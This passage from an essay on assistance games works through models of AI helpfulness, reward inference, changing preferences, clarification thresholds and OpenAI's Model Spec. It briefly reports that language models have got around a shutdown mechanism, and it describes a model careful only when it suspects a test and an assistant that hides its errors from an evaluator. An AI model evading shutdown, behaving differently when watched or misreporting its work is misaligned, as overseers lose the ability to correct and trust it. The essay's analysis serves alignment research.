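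| Minecraft | Human, assistant | Shared | Only she sees the plan | Imitates real builders and plans ahead | Approximate best response | People use fewer actions with its help | They use as many as when alone |
| Simulated users | User, assistant | Shared, scored by a judge | Only the user sees the task | A language model plays her | Approximate best response | It asks more often about ambiguous requests | It asks as often about clear ones |

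Tests with AssistanceZero and CollabLLM were consistent with the last two predictions. An experimenter could test the first two with little more than volunteers, by paying them for a particular shape or mix of supplies.

### Changing one entry

In the off-switch game with payoffs of +10 and −20, changing only the model of the human can change what the assistant does. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure its action is good waits for a human who errs 5 per cent of the time, but acts without her if she errs 10 per cent of the time.

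In the file-deletion game, the assistant runs legacy code without asking because the human can't tell which code it has. If it can send her one message naming the code, she allows legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0. Always asking then earns an average of 2, compared with 7/4 before, and running legacy code without asking becomes a mistake.

If the designer leaves these entries blank, a defender of the theory can explain whatever the assistant does, by saying that it must have been unsure if it asked, or must have thought the human unreliable if it acted. To get a prediction, the designer has to fill in the entries before looking at the behaviour.

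Even then, a game can fail in three ways that require different tests. The theorem may not follow from the assumptions, people may not act as the human model assumes, or the trained system may not play the prescribed policy.

Only the first of these can be settled by calculation alone, as with the correction to Nayebi's limit on the discount factor. No observation of an AI system can refute a valid theorem, but the looser claim that any helpful assistant will let people switch it off is false, because language models have got around a shutdown mechanism.

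### Whether people act as the human model assumes

Milli and Dragan found that real teachers didn't teach as their model predicted, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that reward-maximising models were very bad at predicting what Minecraft builders would do. In both cases, the researchers could see the failure because they had given the participants their goals. An assistant in someone's home isn't given the person's goals, so it has to work out from the same actions both what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

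Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all her skills, habits and biases. Her policy is π = p(R). They proved that even an assistant that knew π perfectly, and could therefore predict her every action, couldn't recover p and R from her behaviour alone.

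Someone who always buys white wine may want it for fish and choose well, want a wine for pasta and reliably choose the wrong bottle, or have no preference and buy white out of habit. All three accounts predict the same purchases. In general, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Watching her in more situations therefore doesn't reveal her reward function. Whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

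The obvious reply is that the first account is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, and find that it doesn't favour the sensible one. Let −p be a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so a person who wants the reverse of everything she appears to want, and always fails to get it, takes only a few more characters to describe than the ordinary person. Among the very shortest programs is one in which she wants exactly what she does, whatever it is. She then never makes a mistake, and an assistant that accepted this account would help her repeat every slip.

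They argue, without proving it, that a realistic account is longer because it has to include her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right account happened to be the shortest. But the first theorem is enough to show that inference needs what they call normative assumptions, which no observation can supply. People presumably share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

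An assistance game already includes an assumption of this kind, because its human model is a planner. The theorem is therefore not an objection to assistance games as such, but it does mean that designers can't check the human model using only the behaviour from which the assistant will infer the reward. A good fit to that behaviour is very weak evidence for the model. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen fits the standard model of a noisily rational person under some reward. Fitting that model will return a reward even for a person who doesn't make decisions that way, and the reward may not be hers.

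The size of the resulting errors is hard to predict. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites proofs that a wrong human model almost always leads to a wrong reward, and that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It proposes learning the human model from data. If the data include each person's true reward, as the Minecraft recordings do, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem doesn't arise. But developers then have to assume that people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue goals an experimenter gives them, which is plausible for building a house but less so for choosing a career.

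Some ambiguity remains even if the human model is exactly right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "potential" that depends on the state. Roughly, if a bonus for entering the kitchen is always cancelled by a penalty for leaving, it doesn't change what a person does, so the assistant can't tell from her behaviour whether the bonus exists. This is harmless until the assistant acts in an environment with different dynamics. More data can help with this ambiguity, unlike with unknown biases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that watching someone in environments with sufficiently different dynamics lets the assistant apply what it has learned in new ones, even if it never identifies the reward completely.

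### Whether there is one reward to find

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin was right, it cannot fully represent what a person values. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) uses this argument against assistance games, which let the assistant be uncertain about which utility function the human has, but not about whether she has one.

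Benavoli and colleagues' incomplete preferences are a partial answer, because they let an assistant represent options that its principal can't compare. Spizzirri replies that the assistant must still weigh her values after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask her every time. That is true, but a human assistant has the same three choices and often manages. The assistant could also learn how she would like to settle conflicts between her values. Spizzirri objects that these preferences are also values and can conflict in the same way.

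Spizzirri also worries that an AI system changes the world its designers had in mind when they chose its objective. Designers might require an assistant to get explicit consent before it does anything important. If users then grow attached to the assistant, they may agree to things they would once have refused, and their consent no longer means what it did. Spizzirri argues that regular retraining only partly solves this problem, because the system pursues a fixed objective between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values keep developing through its interactions with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one.

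These arguments matter most for systems that act independently in many parts of life. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for a supervised tool with a limited task. Every assistant in the experiments so far fits that description. A task defined by a blueprint, for example, doesn't require weighing liberty against equality.

Even if a person has a utility function today, it may be different next year, and her assistant may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He rates being shown them at −100 at first, and at +100 once they have made him a believer. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will show him conspiracy theories in any run of more than two rounds, since −100 + 100 +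 100 is positive. A system that always uses his initial ratings will leave him alone, but if he is already a believer when it starts, it will keep him one.

This question doesn't arise in CIRL, which fixes θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a guarantee for a changing θ, but it doesn't cover Bob, whose wishes change in response to what the system does.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what an assistant should maximise when preferences change. Each either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many settings the assistant can only do nothing. They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers which influence is legitimate. If the system were introducing Bob to opera instead, the same numbers might describe a good education. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory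 of how to do it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system influences a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed under some baseline, such as a human tutor, then caps both the shift at each step and the total shift. How much influence this allows depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and nobody can observe how the same person's preferences would have developed under it.

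An assistant can adapt to a change in a person's preferences more easily than it can judge the change. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tested a tutoring system trained only on students with fixed preferences. Partway through a lesson, the student's preference switched between direct and interactive teaching. The system's replies suited the student better than those of a version fixed on direct teaching 61 per cent of the time, a version fixed on interactive teaching 68 per cent of the time, and an ideal version that knew about the switch in advance 43 per cent of the time. The experimenters caused every switch, so the test doesn't show whether the system would avoid causing one itself.

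A game therefore has to state whether θ can change and whether the assistant can change it. Otherwise, an assistant that makes Bob a believer and then satisfies him looks like a success.

### Whether a trained system plays the policy

A game could describe people accurately and still fail to describe the assistant that developers produce. Training searches a vast space of programs for one that does well on the training examples. Developers can see how the resulting program behaves on those examples, but they didn't design how it works, and many other programs would behave the same way on them.

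One such program might keep track of what a user could mean and ask for clarification when it is too unsure. Another might ask whenever a request has fewer than ten words, because the ambiguous requests in training happened to be short. Their scores would be the same until somebody wrote a long ambiguous request. An assistance game describes how the first program should behave once people are using it, but doesn't provide a way to make training produce that program instead of the second.

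People watching an AI system thus face much the same problem as an assistant watching a person. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from a system's goals to its beliefs about how the world works. Because different beliefs can explain the same observed behaviour, the paper examines what range of actions the system might take in a new situation.

The problem is smaller if designers build in part of the reasoning. For example, researchers can compare the plan AssistanceZero predicts with the actual plan. But its network played just as well without the search, so even in this case training had produced a policy that nobody wrote.

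Testers can still rule out many programs by looking beyond the training examples. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) argues that researchers working on assistance games have concentrated on how systems learn good behaviour and said little about how to evaluate it. Duffey proposes simulating a policy in many possible futures and rejecting it if it breaks a constraint too often or if its average loss in the worst cases is too high. This could reveal a rare disaster hidden by a good average, if the simulator includes the circumstances that cause it.

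### Turning a slogan into a threshold

Almost any behaviour is consistent with "treat instructions as evidence of intent", a phrase that seems to summarise assistance games. Specifying numbers makes the idea testable.

A user writes "Send the report to Sam", and she knows two people called Sam, a colleague and a client. The payoff to both her and the assistant is +10 if the report goes to the right one and −10 if it goes to the wrong one. A question lowers the payoff by 1. She knows which Sam she means, and she will answer correctly. The assistant gives the likelier reading a probability of p, based on whom she has meant by such requests before. Sending the report at once is worth

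10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

and asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The assistant's best response is to ask if p is below 0.95. If nine in ten of her requests like this one have meant the colleague, it should ask.

More generally, let G be the gain from the right reading, L the loss from the wrong one and c the cost of a question. The assistant should ask if

p < 1 − c/(G + L)

| | G | L | c | Ask if p is below |
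|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original case** | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| **She is in a meeting** | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.80 |
| **The report is confidential** | 10 | 90 | 1 | 0.99 |
| **The report hardly matters** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

At p = 0.9, the assistant asks in the original case but not if she is in a meeting. In the last case it never asks, because the more likely of two readings always has a probability of at least 0.5. The threshold also depends on the human model. If she misreads the question and answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, asking is worth 8 instead of 9, and the original threshold falls to 0.90.

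To test a trained assistant, researchers could collect requests from people whose intentions they know and group the requests by how often each wording had each meaning. They could then measure how often the assistant asked for clarification in each group. If it asked at p = 0.97 in the original case, it would be asking above the threshold, but researchers couldn't tell from this whether it was underconfident or treated a mistake as worse than about −23. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here to the assistant, whose beliefs and goals are hidden.

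Testing how the assistant's behaviour changes is safer. If the wording stays the same and a mistake becomes more serious, the assistant should ask at least as often, and if questions become more burdensome, it should ask no more often. A program that asks whenever a request is short would fail, because its behaviour wouldn't change. Numbers would also help in judging CollabLLM, which sometimes asked users to clarify questions that were already clear. Whether it did so too often depends on how clear the questions were and how much a wrong answer would have mattered.

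### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In this version, models are meant to understand people's intentions and use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, which is close to the slogan about instructions and intent.

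Some items on the checklist are easy to fill in. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The user knows what she intends, and the model has the conversation, its memories and other context as evidence of her intent.

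The payoff is harder to specify. The Spec gives five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), observes that these often conflict. Without a common scale or a complete ranking, the values don't determine how much harm outweighs how much faithfulness, so the game has no defined payoff to maximise.

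*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, summarises the new guidance on asking questions. If something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should ask or state its assumptions. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed. The threshold formula gives the same result. If paying the right account is worth 10, paying a fraudster loses 990 and asking loses 1, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.9 per cent sure the account is right.

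But a simple rule to ask whenever bank details change would give the same answer. Many of the Spec's new examples are poor tests for a similar reason. Mowshowitz complains that their answers are overdetermined, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

A better test is a case where the Spec and an assistance game prescribe different actions. Suppose the user writes "Send the report to Sam, the client", but her history makes it 97 per cent likely that she meant the colleague. With the original payoffs, the assistant in the game sends the report to the colleague without asking, because 97 per cent is above the threshold. KIberblick reports that under the Spec, preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. The model should therefore send the report to the client or check with the user.

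In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can suggest that a user reconsider before sending an angry email, but it mustn't treat its prediction of her second thoughts as a decision she has made. Unlike deference in the off-switch game, this deference doesn't fade as the model becomes more confident. A designer could reproduce it in this case by adding a penalty for overriding an explicit instruction. Overriding is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9, so any penalty above 0.4 would make the assistant ask.

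The Spec sets a standard for models and doesn't predict their behavior, so a model that emailed the colleague wouldn't refute it. OpenAI has said that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America. Testers can hold a model to a standard without knowing any payoffs if the rule is definite enough. A single case can show that a model broke the rule against overriding explicit instructions, or the rule against claiming to have deleted a memory when it doesn't know that it has. To test the instruction to ask when something is unclear, testers first need a threshold for how unclear it must be.

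The Spec also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation. Any test of the trained system depends on models doing this, because a model that is careful only when it suspects it is being tested will pass even though it isn't careful the rest of the time.

### Games between two policies

Some training methods use game theory without making the human a player. In the preference games that Cai and colleagues survey, the players are two policies for a language model. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people would prefer its answer to the other's. Developers model these probabilities using comparisons that people supply, and people have no further part in the game.

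The approach can handle preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. A reward function would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The game still has an equilibrium in which both policies give each answer a third of the time, because such a policy wins half its comparisons against any opponent.

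The checklist for this game looks quite different from the one for an assistance game.

| | Preference game |
|---|---|
| **Players** | Two policies |
| **Payoff** | Opposed: one policy's win is the other's loss |
| **Who knows what** | Neither policy has private information |
| **Human model** | A fixed probability of preferring each answer to each other answer |
| **Solution concept** | Equilibrium |
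| **Prediction** | The trained policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other |
| **Refuted if** | People prefer some other policy more than half the time |

The solution concept also matters here. Some methods train a policy against a fixed opponent. If that opponent always answers B, the best response is to answer A every time, which loses to C 60 per cent of the time. Cai and colleagues describe a measure of this weakness called the duality gap, which is the best score any opponent can get against a policy minus the worst score the policy can get against any opponent. Always answering A has a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while the equal mixture has a gap of zero.

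Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the guarantee of winning half the time applies only without that penalty. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are. Researchers can check both limitations by showing people more answers.

Cai and colleagues call a policy aligned if no other policy can beat it in this way. This is a weaker claim than the one made in an assistance game. No θ is hidden from the policies, so they have nothing to learn from the user, and a policy asks a question only if people tend to prefer questions to answers. Nothing that happens after the comparison affects a policy's payoff. In the software installation example, an evaluator who sees only the log may prefer the assistant that hides its errors, and that assistant then wins the game.
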